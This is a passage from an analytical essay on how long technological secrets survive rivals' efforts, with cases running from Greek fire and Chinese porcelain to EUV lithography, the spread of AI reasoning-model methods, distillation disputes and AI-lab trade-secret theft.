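An American material code-named Fogbank allows a partial test, because its makers had to relearn their own process. The United States produced Fogbank for nuclear warheads until the late 1980s, then closed the plant. When it needed more to refurbish the Navy's W76 warheads, it could no longer make the material. GAO found that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Gilli and Gilli, who use the case to show how little documents preserve, say that recovering the process took ten years of work and cost more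 than $90 million.

Los Alamos described one of the causes in 2009. The raw material used in the 1980s contained an impurity that the finished product needed. The new plant's better purification removed the impurity and so helped cause the problem, although modern analysis also helped identify the problem. Nobody knew in the 1980s that the impurity was needed, so no spy could have stolen that fact.

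The government had the money, the motive and samples of the finished material, but it still took a decade to succeed without the original team. Losing tacit knowledge seems to delay a determined and wealthy state by years, and none of the delays described here lasted for generations.

### The machines that print chips

Factories make the most advanced chips by printing patterns on silicon with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that do this. In each machine, a laser hits tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, which makes the tin give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses.

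Hiroo Kinoshita, a Japanese engineer, publicly presented the first images made this way in 1986. Factories began to use the method for mass production only in about 2018 and 2019, after ASML and its suppliers had spent decades on it. Nikon and Canon, which had once led the market for chip-printing machines, gave up on EUV during that time. They had money and long experience, and no export ban stopped them, so ASML's monopoly cannot rest mainly on secrecy or government controls.

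The known thefts from ASML covered far less than a complete machine. In 2018 a California jury found that XTAL, a company founded by former employees of an ASML subsidiary, had taken software that prepares chip patterns for printing. In 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken technical data. China may have gained more by recruiting people. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, partly with components from older ASML machines. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

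Buying an EUV machine would be easier than building one, but under export controls the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. This also deprives Chinese engineers of a current model to take apart, and of the ASML technicians who would keep it running and train their staff. But the controls have probably strengthened China's effort to build its own machine, because Chinese chipmakers would have little reason to wait for an untried domestic one if they could buy from ASML.

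Chinese factories have had to rely on the previous generation of machines, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV). With repeated exposures, these can make 7-nanometer-class chips, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did not expect China to make these machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. The next month The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing them, with the first due at three Chinese chipmakers before the end of the year.

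The forecast may be less wrong than it looks. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes the start of production as a step toward limited commercial deployment. Still, China has moved from DUV prototypes to production, and the J-20 also began with a few aircraft a year.

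China is much further behind in EUV. James reported in August 2026 that its prototype had still produced no chips. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt light source and said that 90% of it was Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the source three to five years from mass production, with power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. ASML's machines needed about 250 watts for high-volume production, a level they had reached by about 2017, and the Chinese source has 6% of that power. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, is also skeptical of the publicity.

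If the start-up keeps to that schedule, China could have a usable light source between 2029 and 2031, 10 to 13 years after factories elsewhere began mass production with EUV. It would still need the mirrors, the moving stages that position the silicon, and factory staff who know how to keep the machine running.

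## The longest-kept secrets

Few of the secrets described so far lasted 20 years against a rival who was trying to get them. If secrets can last much longer, the evidence should be in the famous cases, which popular histories say lasted for centuries or even millennia. Several of these were shorter-lived or less secret than claimed. Sometimes the starting date is a legend, or a neighbor learned the technique long before the people in the story did. Sometimes the holders hid the secret only from the public.

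The table gives the dates that seem defensible. Many of the older ones are approximate, and nearly all the numbers of holders are guesses.

| Secret | Start | End | Length | Holders | Kept from | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese silkworm farming | About 115 BC, when official exports began | About AD 552 | About 670 years | Very many | Rome and Byzantium | Monks smuggled out eggs |
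| Chinese porcelain | About AD 600 | 1708 | About 1,100 years | Thousands | Europe | Independent invention in Saxony |
| Meissen porcelain | 1708 | 1719 | 11 years | A few | Vienna | A worker changed sides |
| Venetian mirrors | 1507 | Early 1600s (England), 1660s (France) | 110 to 160 years | Perhaps hundreds | England and France | Workers emigrated |
| Greek fire | About 670 | 904 or later | At least 230 years | A few | Arabs and Bulgars | Perhaps copied, later lost |
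| Obstetric forceps | About 1600 | 1720s | About 120 years | About seven over four generations | Other doctors and midwives | Leaks and independent invention |
| Breaking of Enigma | 1940 | 1942 or 1943 | 2 to 3 years | Thousands | Soviet Union | A spy |
| Breaking of Enigma | 1940 | 1974 | 34 years | About 12,000 | British public | A memoir |
| Soviet biological weapons program | Early 1970s | 1989 | About 16 years | Tens of thousands | Western governments | A defector |
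| An American cipher machine patent | 1936 | 2000 | 64 years | Unknown | The public | Official release |

### Silk

By the usual account, China kept the secret of silk for about 3,000 years, until monks brought silkworm eggs to the Byzantine emperor Justinian around AD 552. But people elsewhere may also have known how to work silk. *New Evidence for Early Silk in the Indus Civilization* (Good, Kenoyer and Meadow, 2009) examines threads preserved inside ornaments from two ancient cities in what is now Pakistan. The threads from one city, Harappa, date from about 2450 to 2200 BC, only a few centuries after the earliest Chinese silk the paper cites. They came from wild South Asian moths.

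A thread from the other Indus city appeared to be reeled silk. Reeling unwinds a whole cocoon in one long strand, so the moth must be killed before it eats its way out. Scholars had thought that only the Chinese knew how to reel silk until the early centuries AD. Unlike Chinese silk makers, the workers had left the natural gum on the fibers. The evidence is a few microscopic fibers, and it does not show that anyone in the Indus valley bred silkworms.

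The domesticated Chinese silkworm was therefore still worth having, but other foreign countries had it before Byzantium did. A Chinese chronicle of the third century AD describes people in Japan raising silkworms. The Buddhist traveler Xuanzang visited the Central Asian kingdom of Khotan in the seventh century and heard that, long before, a Chinese princess had hidden silkworm eggs in her headdress when she went there to marry a king.

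The count should also start later, because China began formal exports of silk only around 119 to 115 BC, as Good and colleagues note. Most of the 3,000 years had passed by then, and probably few foreigners had been trying to copy a cloth they had hardly seen. Counted from the first formal exports, the secret was kept for at most about 400 years from Japan and about 670 from the Romans and Byzantines.

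That silk-making stayed secret for 670 years is weak evidence that anyone guarded it well. Pliny the Elder, writing in the first century AD, thought people combed silk off the leaves of trees. No surviving record describes a Roman attempt to get silkworms before Justinian, who wanted to stop buying silk from Persia. According to the historian Procopius, monks offered to help, Justinian promised them a reward, and they brought back the eggs in one trip.

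### Porcelain and mirrors

Chinese potters were making porcelain by about AD 600, from a white clay and a ground stone that fuse at very high temperatures. Korean potters learned to make it some centuries later. Japan began around 1616, with the help of Korean potters whom Japanese armies had carried off in the 1590s. Europeans also tried to make porcelain, but for a long time they failed.

In 1575 a workshop belonging to the Medici, the rulers of Florence, began making imitation porcelain from clay and glassy materials. It was expensive and often collapsed in the kiln, and the workshop closed after its patron died in 1587. French factories sold soft imitations a century later. In January 1708, in Dresden, the scholar Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus and the alchemist Johann Friedrich Böttger produced true porcelain. Tschirnhaus had used large lenses to focus sunlight on minerals and find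 out which would melt, and Böttger was working as a prisoner of Augustus, the ruler of Saxony.

They worked without a Chinese recipe, although one could be obtained. In 1712 François Xavier d'Entrecolles, a French Jesuit living in the porcelain city of Jingdezhen, described the materials and the process in a letter home. He had learned much of it from converts who worked in the industry, and he reported that a single piece might pass through the hands of 70 workers. Thousands of people knew the secret, but it had stayed out of Europe because very few Europeans could get to Jingdezhen and talk to them.

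Later events in Saxony support this explanation. Augustus put his porcelain factory in a castle at Meissen and let only a few people know the recipes. In 1719 one of them, Samuel Stöltzel, left for Vienna and helped a new factory there make porcelain, which ended the Saxons' secret after 11 years. Far fewer people knew the secret in Saxony than in China, and the Saxons watched them much more closely, but rivals a few days' journey away could offer them better jobs.

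Venice also struggled to stop its glassmakers from taking their methods abroad. In 1291 the city moved its furnaces to the island of Murano, mainly because of the risk of fire, and it forbade the workers to emigrate, but many did. By 1575 a Venetian was making Venetian-style glass in London, and in 1612 the Florentine priest Antonio Neri published a book of glassmaking recipes.

The secret of making mirrors lasted a little longer. In 1507 two men from Murano asked for the sole right to make them from clear glass, saying that only one workshop in Germany already knew how. If that was true, Venice's most famous secret did not originate there. In the early 1600s Sir Robert Mansell was making mirrors in England with Italian workers. In 1665 the French minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert recruited a group from Murano. Venice tried to get them back with threats and promises, and when two of them died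 suddenly in 1667, people suspected poison. Most of the others went home, but by then the French company had learned enough to continue without them. The Venetian law, like Britain's later bans on emigration, could not stop skilled people from taking a better offer.

### Greek fire

Greek fire may be the best example of a weapon that a state kept secret from its enemies for centuries. Southern Cross University describes it as a burning liquid that Byzantine sailors sprayed from a metal tube in the bow of a ship. It stuck to whatever it hit and kept burning on water. World History Encyclopedia's *Greek Fire* credits the invention to Kallinikos, a refugee who fled Muslim-held Syria for Constantinople in 668, and says that only a select few knew the recipe.

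Foreigners asked for Greek fire, and around 950 the emperor Constantine VII advised his son on how to refuse them. He warned that a general had once given some to foreigners in return for gifts, and that fire from heaven had then consumed him as he entered a church. In 812 the Bulgars captured 36 of the tubes used to spray it and a supply of the liquid, but no record shows that they used either. They may have lacked the skill to heat and pump the liquid safely.

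It is harder to tell how long the Byzantines kept Greek fire secret from the Arabs, who had their own petroleum weapons and usually threw them in pots. John Kaminiates, a priest who described the Arab attack on Thessalonica in 904, wrote that the attackers blew fire through tubes. If he was right and the weapon was much the same as Greek fire, the secret had lasted about 230 years against the empire's most capable enemy. Otherwise, it may have lasted several centuries more.

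Nobody knows when the Byzantines lost the recipe for Greek fire. According to Southern Cross University, it died with the empire in 1453, but it was probably lost earlier. Roland (2017), in *Secrecy, technology, and war*, ends his account of Greek fire in 1204, when crusaders captured Constantinople, and the chroniclers of that siege do not mention the defenders using it. So few people knew the recipe that a palace coup or an epidemic could have wiped out the knowledge. The empire may also have lost its source of petroleum, which was probably the region around Crimea, according to World History Encyclopedia.

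### The Chamberlens' forceps

Distance or a military frontier protected most of these secrets, but the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons and physicians, kept theirs from competitors in the same city. Their secret was the obstetric forceps, which grip a baby's head during a difficult birth. Hektoen International (2025) credits the invention to Peter Chamberlen the Elder, who died in 1631. The exact date is unknown, but 1600 is a reasonable guess.

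Any doctor who saw the forceps could have had a smith copy them, so the Chamberlen family had to keep them hidden. Dittrick Medical History Center's *Secrets! The curious history of the Chamberlen forceps* describes how the family traveled to births in closed carriages and, according to rumor, carried the forceps in a golden box that needed two people to lift. They reportedly blindfolded the mother, sent everyone else out of the room and made noise with clappers to confuse anyone listening at the door.

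The Chamberlens tried several times to sell the secret. Early in the nineteenth century, the occupant of their old house in Essex found a trapdoor to a hidden closet. According to Gooch's *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, the closet contained forceps and a petition in which one of the Chamberlens hinted to the House of Commons that he would reveal his method for money. Phillips, in *Men-Midwives of the past*, says that Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris in 1670 hoping to sell it. He tried to deliver the baby of a woman with a deformed pelvis, but failed and fatally ruptured her uterus. The Science Museum Group thinks he sold the secret in 1692 to the Dutch obstetrician Roonhuysen.

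If three Chamberlens knew the secret at any one time, the family held it for about 360 person-years over 120 years. Its members tried to sell it three times, or once every 120 person-years. Quist estimated one betrayal per 100,000 people with security clearances, which is one per 100,000 person-years if read as a yearly rate. The comparison is loose, because the Chamberlens owned their secret and broke no oath by selling it. But limiting a secret to a few people protects it much less when each of them could make a fortune by revealing it.

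The secret survived these attempts because the buyers either did not pay or had the same motive to keep quiet. A 1782 review of Herbiniaux's *A Treatise on Different Laborious Deliveries and on Polypi of the Uterus* says that Roonhuysen's instrument was very profitable for him and for those he and his successors let into the secret. The instrument was a lever rather than a pair of forceps, so it is unclear exactly what Chamberlen sold.

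Meanwhile, other people were getting forceps. One nineteenth-century reviewer of *The Principles and Practice of Obstetric Medicine* saw strong reason to believe that an English practitioner called Drinkwater had a pair much earlier than 1725, a date the book's author had marked as doubtful. Jan Palfijn, a surgeon from Ghent, showed his own version in Paris in the early 1720s. By the 1730s forceps were common knowledge, according to the Science Museum Group. Phillips wrote that the family would "never be forgiven" for withholding, for their own profit, something women in labor badly needed.

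### Bletchley Park and Biopreparat

The British codebreaking center at Bletchley Park seems to contradict any rule that a secret should have few holders. Its staff first read messages from Enigma, the main German cipher machine, in January 1940, building on methods that Polish mathematicians had developed since 1932. British Heritage's *Top-Secret ULTRA* (2000) says that the 12,000 people who worked there neither spoke nor wrote about it for three decades after the war. At Quist's rate, again read as yearly, a secret with that many holders has less than a 2% chance of lasting 34 years.

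The British public did not learn the secret for 34 years, but Quist was estimating the chance that someone would tell a foreign government. John Cairncross, the spy who had probably given Moscow the MAUD report on the atomic bomb, joined Bletchley in 1942. By 1943 he was passing decrypted German messages to his Soviet handler.

The codebreaking stayed secret from the public partly because the staff had signed the Official Secrets Act and most had seen only a small part of the work. After the war, British officials also checked memoirs and official histories and kept the codebreaking out of them, and outsiders had little reason to look for it. In 1973 Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer who had worked with the Poles, told part of the story in French. Frederick Winterbotham's memoir *The Ultra Secret* followed in 1974. A codebreaker who reviewed it for the CIA wrote about becoming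 reconciled to "the inevitability of publication".

The methods stayed secret after the wartime codebreaking became public knowledge. Historians writing in the early 1980s still had no access to the technical files, and GCHQ did not release two of Alan Turing's wartime papers on the mathematics of codebreaking until 2012.

Keeping the secret from Germany for a little over five years, until the war ended in 1945, was the greater achievement. Germany was highly capable and had good reason to be suspicious. Its navy investigated more than once why the Allies seemed to know where its submarines were, and each time it concluded that Enigma was safe.

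Even more people shared the secret of the Soviet biological weapons program. In the early 1970s, soon after signing the treaty that bans such weapons, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization, to develop them. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found this plausible. The American government did not believe it, but had no idea how large the program was until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in October 1989.

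Biopreparat is a poor example of a long-lived technical secret, because Moscow was mainly hiding that it was breaking the treaty. The United States had run its own biological weapons program until 1969 and was not trying to obtain Soviet methods. Similarly, the Soviet centrifuge technique reached Washington in about four years, but the plants stayed hidden for 34. At least in a closed country, a government seems able to hide what thousands of people are doing for much longer than the methods they use.

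### Secrets that the law has not released

The longest-kept official secrets are even weaker evidence of what rivals know. In October 1936 the American codebreaker William Friedman applied for a patent on a cipher machine. The U.S. Patent Office's *Secrecy Order* (1947) barred him from disclosing it. The office granted the patent in 2000, 64 years after he applied and after he had died. Hot Air's *The U.S. government's secret inventions* (2018) points out that the technology was by then decades out of date.

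Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office must block a patent and forbid the inventor to describe the invention if a defense agency says disclosure would harm national security. This applies even to inventors who have never worked for the government. Each secrecy order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely.

Some secrecy orders have stayed in force because nobody reviewed them. President Truman declared a national emergency in 1950, and the law exempted secrecy orders from annual review while the emergency lasted. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) reports that the exemption continued until March 1979. In the six months before it ended, officials reviewed the backlog and renewed about 3,300 orders, including some on applications from 1933, 1936 and 1940.

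The committee also found a secrecy order that remained in force after the government had declassified the invention. The patent office imposed the order in 1963 on radar-absorbing tiles for a military aircraft, and it lasted until 1975. The Air Force had declassified the tiles in 1970, partly because the rest of the field had advanced and partly because destroying the classified scrap would have cost about $650,000.

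The habit of leaving secrecy orders in place goes back to the Second World War, when the patent office issued more than 11,000 of them. Four agencies had to agree to lift an order early, and *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) quotes an official who said their "natural tendency" was to be cautious and leave the order in place. Most of the orders ended together in November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained at the end of that year, mainly on nuclear inventions.

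Gross found that the wartime secrecy orders largely kept inventions from the public. New technical terms in the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in print until after the war. But he measured what people published, and a German or Soviet engineer who had learned of an invention would not have written about it in an American journal.

Modern figures give very different impressions of how long secrecy lasts. *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2023) examines lifted secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. These orders lasted 4.1 years on average, and most often just one. But the government lifted only 81 orders in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, when about 6,000 were in force, according to FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. At that rate, about 0.27% a year, orders would have a half-life of about 260 years. Neither figure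 measures how soon a rival learned anything about an invention. The 4.1-year average also excludes every order still in force, and the 260-year half-life mainly reflects how seldom agencies lift old orders.

The orders also differ in strictness. The patent office imposed 356 in fiscal 2024, and 145 of them were of the mildest kind, which restricts exports but lets the inventor share the invention for legitimate business purposes.

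Other inventors keep working while an invention is secret. In January 1983 an inventor applied for a patent on a communications technique, and the patent office made the application secret the next year. The law firm Osha Attorneys reports that a company that acquired the patent later sued at least 21 telecommunications and electronics firms for using the invention. If those claims were sound, those firms had adopted the idea without access to the secret application. But the company made its money from patents rather than products, so it had good reason to interpret this one broadly.

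de Rassenfosse and colleagues have better evidence on the point. They took earlier patents on which a secret invention had built, and compared them with similar patents on which an openly published invention had built. While the order was in force, inventors produced about 40% fewer new inventions based on the first group. So secrecy did slow work in the area, though more than half of the follow-on inventions still appeared.

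Nuclear weapon designs are the most important secrets still officially kept. The US government has kept the design of the 1945 plutonium bomb classified for more than 80 years, although Soviet intelligence had it before the first test. It also still classifies much about the hydrogen bomb, which four other countries had worked out by 1968. Classification may still hinder a small state or a terrorist group, but it has not kept the knowledge from the other major nuclear powers.

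### Why some lasted longer

Limiting a secret to a few people helped the Chamberlens and the Byzantines keep theirs, but the Meissen recipe leaked in 11 years even though only a handful of well-guarded people knew it. A secret that few people know is also easily forgotten. The secret of Chinese porcelain lasted far longer than any of these, although thousands of people knew it.

A product that reveals little about how it was made is probably a greater protection. European collectors owned Chinese porcelain for centuries without being able to tell what was in it. In 1950 a patent lawyer for the US Navy told Congress that he could give anyone a barrel of the Navy's hull paint and defy them to reproduce it "within any reasonable time", according to the House Committee on Government Operations. The Sidewinder missile had no such protection, and Soviet engineers copied it within two or three years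 of receiving one. Better instruments have weakened this protection, as nineteenth-century dye makers found. A modern laboratory could identify the minerals in a porcelain bowl quite quickly.

Silk stayed secret for so long largely because rivals made little effort to learn how to make it. When a rival does try, a secret can be lost quickly. France had bought Venetian mirrors for generations, but once Colbert was willing to pay for workers, it had its own factory within about two years. Effort alone could not produce porcelain as quickly, because Europeans had neither the chemistry nor access to anyone who knew the process. That isolation explains why Meissen took so long to match Jingdezhen, and few valuable techniques have been as isolated since people began to travel and publish as freely as they do now.

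Secrets are easiest to keep when they only have to be kept from the public. Two such secrets lasted for decades, and in both cases the people who most wanted the knowledge already had it. Bletchley Park's work stayed secret for 34 years, and GCHQ did not disclose its public-key cryptography until 20 years after academics had found the same methods.

The longest clearly documented failure by capable rivals to obtain a valuable technique lasted about 133 years, from the Medici workshop's first attempts at porcelain in 1575 to the success in Dresden in 1708. The secret of Greek fire may have lasted a century longer, but it is uncertain what the Arabs tried and when they succeeded. Among neighbors, the longest-kept secret was probably the Chamberlen family's obstetric forceps, at about 120 years. An even longer-kept secret may still be unknown. All three known cases began before 1650, when far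 fewer people were doing research. The longest well-dated modern cases are much shorter. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret from academic researchers for about 16 years, and France took about as long to find the idea behind the American hydrogen bomb.

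## How fast AI laboratories' secrets have spread

The AI secrets whose duration outsiders can work out lasted from a few months to about a year and a half. IBM, by comparison, kept differential cryptanalysis from academics for 16 years. Much of the field's work was never secret. In 2017, for example, eight Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and Google's competitors built on it.

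The leading laboratories have since become more closed. OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3 in 2020, but in 2023 it withheld the size, design, training data and training method of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. It left out the same details for its GPT-5.6 models in 2026, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold some papers back for six months. Its managers presumably thought the delay would give them a useful head start.

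### What a laboratory can lose

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can use the model without knowing how its makers trained it. In February 2023 Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but within about a week anyone could download them. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. There seems to be no public case of a thief taking the weights of a leading laboratory's best model. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a thief would keep quiet and the victim might not know.

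Stolen weights also go out of date within months, and they do not show the thief how to train the next model. Algorithmic insights are more useful for that. These are ideas that let developers train or run a model of a given ability with less computation or data. Many are short enough to remember, so employees take them when they leave. California, where most of the American laboratories are, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, including some who had worked on its reasoning models.

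Anyone who can query a model can also copy some of its behavior by training another model on its answers, without having the original's weights or knowing how it was made. This is called distillation. It resembles reverse engineering, because a laboratory that sells access to a model has to let customers see what it produces.

### From o1-preview to R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The announcement showed that such a model was feasible and roughly how it worked. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that the model improved with more training and with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the detailed training method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

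The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after the release of o1-preview. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after that release, it released R1, with the weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. R1 scored about as well as the full version of o1 on a well-known mathematics competition. The same day, Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced a reasoning model trained in a similar way.

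DeepSeek's paper describes a fairly simple method. The researchers gave an ordinary language model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and training made the better ones more likely. Without any examples of reasoning to copy, the model raised its score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The final model, R1, also learned from examples of readable reasoning. DeepSeek had published the main training algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so it was already working on similar methods.

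Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on an elaborate search through possible steps, or on a second model that graded each step. The paper also reported that DeepSeek had tried both, with little success. Knowing about failures like these would have saved Soviet physicists years on the hydrogen bomb. Within days a group at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a small model, on a number game, for about $30 of computing.

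How much DeepSeek owed to OpenAI is disputed. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In the version of its paper published in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek denied having deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had collected those pages by July 2024, before any reasoning model was public. Distillation may well have improved the underlying model, but it is a poor explanation of the reasoning method, since OpenAI hid o1's reasoning and Moonshot arrived at much the same approach.

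The four months DeepSeek needed after OpenAI announced that the approach worked also understate how long OpenAI kept the secret. Reuters reported in November 2023 that an internal project called Q* had excited OpenAI's staff, and in July 2024 that the project had become Strawberry, the code name later attached to o1. If the central idea dates from 2023, it stayed secret from DeepSeek for at least a year. Mansfield found that rivals learned how an ordinary industrial innovation worked within about a year, so neither period is unusual.

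### The gap between closed and open models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while developers of closed models sell access and keep the weights private. The research group Epoch AI tracks the gap in ability between open and closed models with an index that combines many tests.

| Published | Ability compared | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | 3 months |
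| May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

The last two figures, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, cover narrower abilities, so they are not evidence that the general gap has widened since May. But they suggest that open models can be further behind in some abilities than an average shows.

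The usual calculation also measures how long ago closed models reached the level that open models have reached now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares each new open model with the earliest closed model that scored at least as well. By that method, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which scored 51, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. The best closed model at the time scored 60, and the method does not show how long open models would need to reach that score.

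R1 appeared four months after o1-preview, but *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, no open model had caught up with o1's advance after 11 months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* and say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But they think the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the programming tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

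The gap between closed and open models would exist even if the laboratories had no secrets, because training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was the first open-weight model broadly comparable to GPT-4, which had come out 16 months earlier. Meta is thought to have used more computation on it than OpenAI used on GPT-4, so obtaining the chips probably accounted for part of the delay. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) links the gap to how open models are funded. If investors stopped paying for open models, the gap would grow even if laboratories guarded their secrets no better than before.

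Other factors make the gap look smaller than the laboratories' real lead. Distillation can raise an open model's scores without its developer learning the original method. The index also covers only released models, and laboratories use some of their best ones internally first. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI described an internal model as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). A gap of four months therefore measures lead time between products, and any particular secret could last for more or less time than that.

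### Theft and imitation

The best-documented theft from an AI company involved Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The documents were about the chips and systems that Google uses to train large models. In 2023 Ding founded a company in China, and prosecutors said the company's documents showed plans to replicate Google's computing platform. Google discovered the theft in December 2023, about 19 months after it began.

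In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco took three hours to convict Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). The judge, Vince Chhabria, later set aside the espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Business Today, 2026), but the trade-secret convictions stood. On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and one year less a day in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026), compared with ten years in prison for the engineer who took TSMC's chip secrets in Taiwan.

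The convictions establish what Ding took, but they are not evidence that it saved any Chinese laboratory time. A new company with Google's documents would still have needed a huge number of chips.

American laboratories also accuse one another of stealing secrets. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging a wider campaign to poach staff for their secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the second complaint, but allowed xAI to amend it, because xAI had described misconduct by people OpenAI had hired but not by OpenAI itself. A laboratory can evidently employ people who know a rival's secrets without a court finding that it stole them.

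In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek to a congressional committee the same month.

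Anthropic and OpenAI can detect such campaigns because they see their own traffic. But they also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic has used the issue to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. The number of exchanges does not measure how much the imitators' models improved. If Anthropic's account is right, competitors can begin imitating a model's behavior within a day of its release.

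### Can AI systems reinvent what a laboratory hides?

In the older cases, only humans rediscovered secrets. If AI systems could do so too, independent invention might become much faster, since a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes the most direct test so far of independent invention by AI models, an Epoch AI experiment in which models had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper they had never seen. The human technique lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Two newer models already knew of the technique from their training data. They did better, but knowing the main idea was not enough for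 them to fully solve the task.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the scientists who had written the papers rejected both results.

These experiments were small: the first covered one technique and the second covered two papers. They also tested models working alone, whereas a rival laboratory would have its own researchers. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave people eight hours to make a training program run faster with the help of either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But making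 a program faster is a well-defined task with a clear score, and finding a new idea seldom is.

AI systems have done much better in mathematics, where they can start from an exact question and a computer can check the answer. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had made in the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from an n-by-n grid of numbers. The conjecture holds that the additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grow faster than any fixed power of n. Anthropic's model proved that the number of steps must be at least

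2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some constant c above zero, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. Since n^k equals 2^(k log n) when the logarithm is to base 2, any exponent on log n above 1 eventually beats every fixed power k. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, a slightly weaker result that settles the same conjecture.

*OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (miho, 2026) calls the two proofs independent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought on a first look that their techniques were similar (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Both proofs compress the problem and then use diagonalization, an old way of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, and that OpenAI published about four hours after Anthropic.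 The different steps and the weaker bound make it unlikely that OpenAI simply reworked Anthropic's paper in that time, but they don't rule out an earlier hint. The models had also learned from much the same mathematical literature, which could lead them to similar ideas without any contact.

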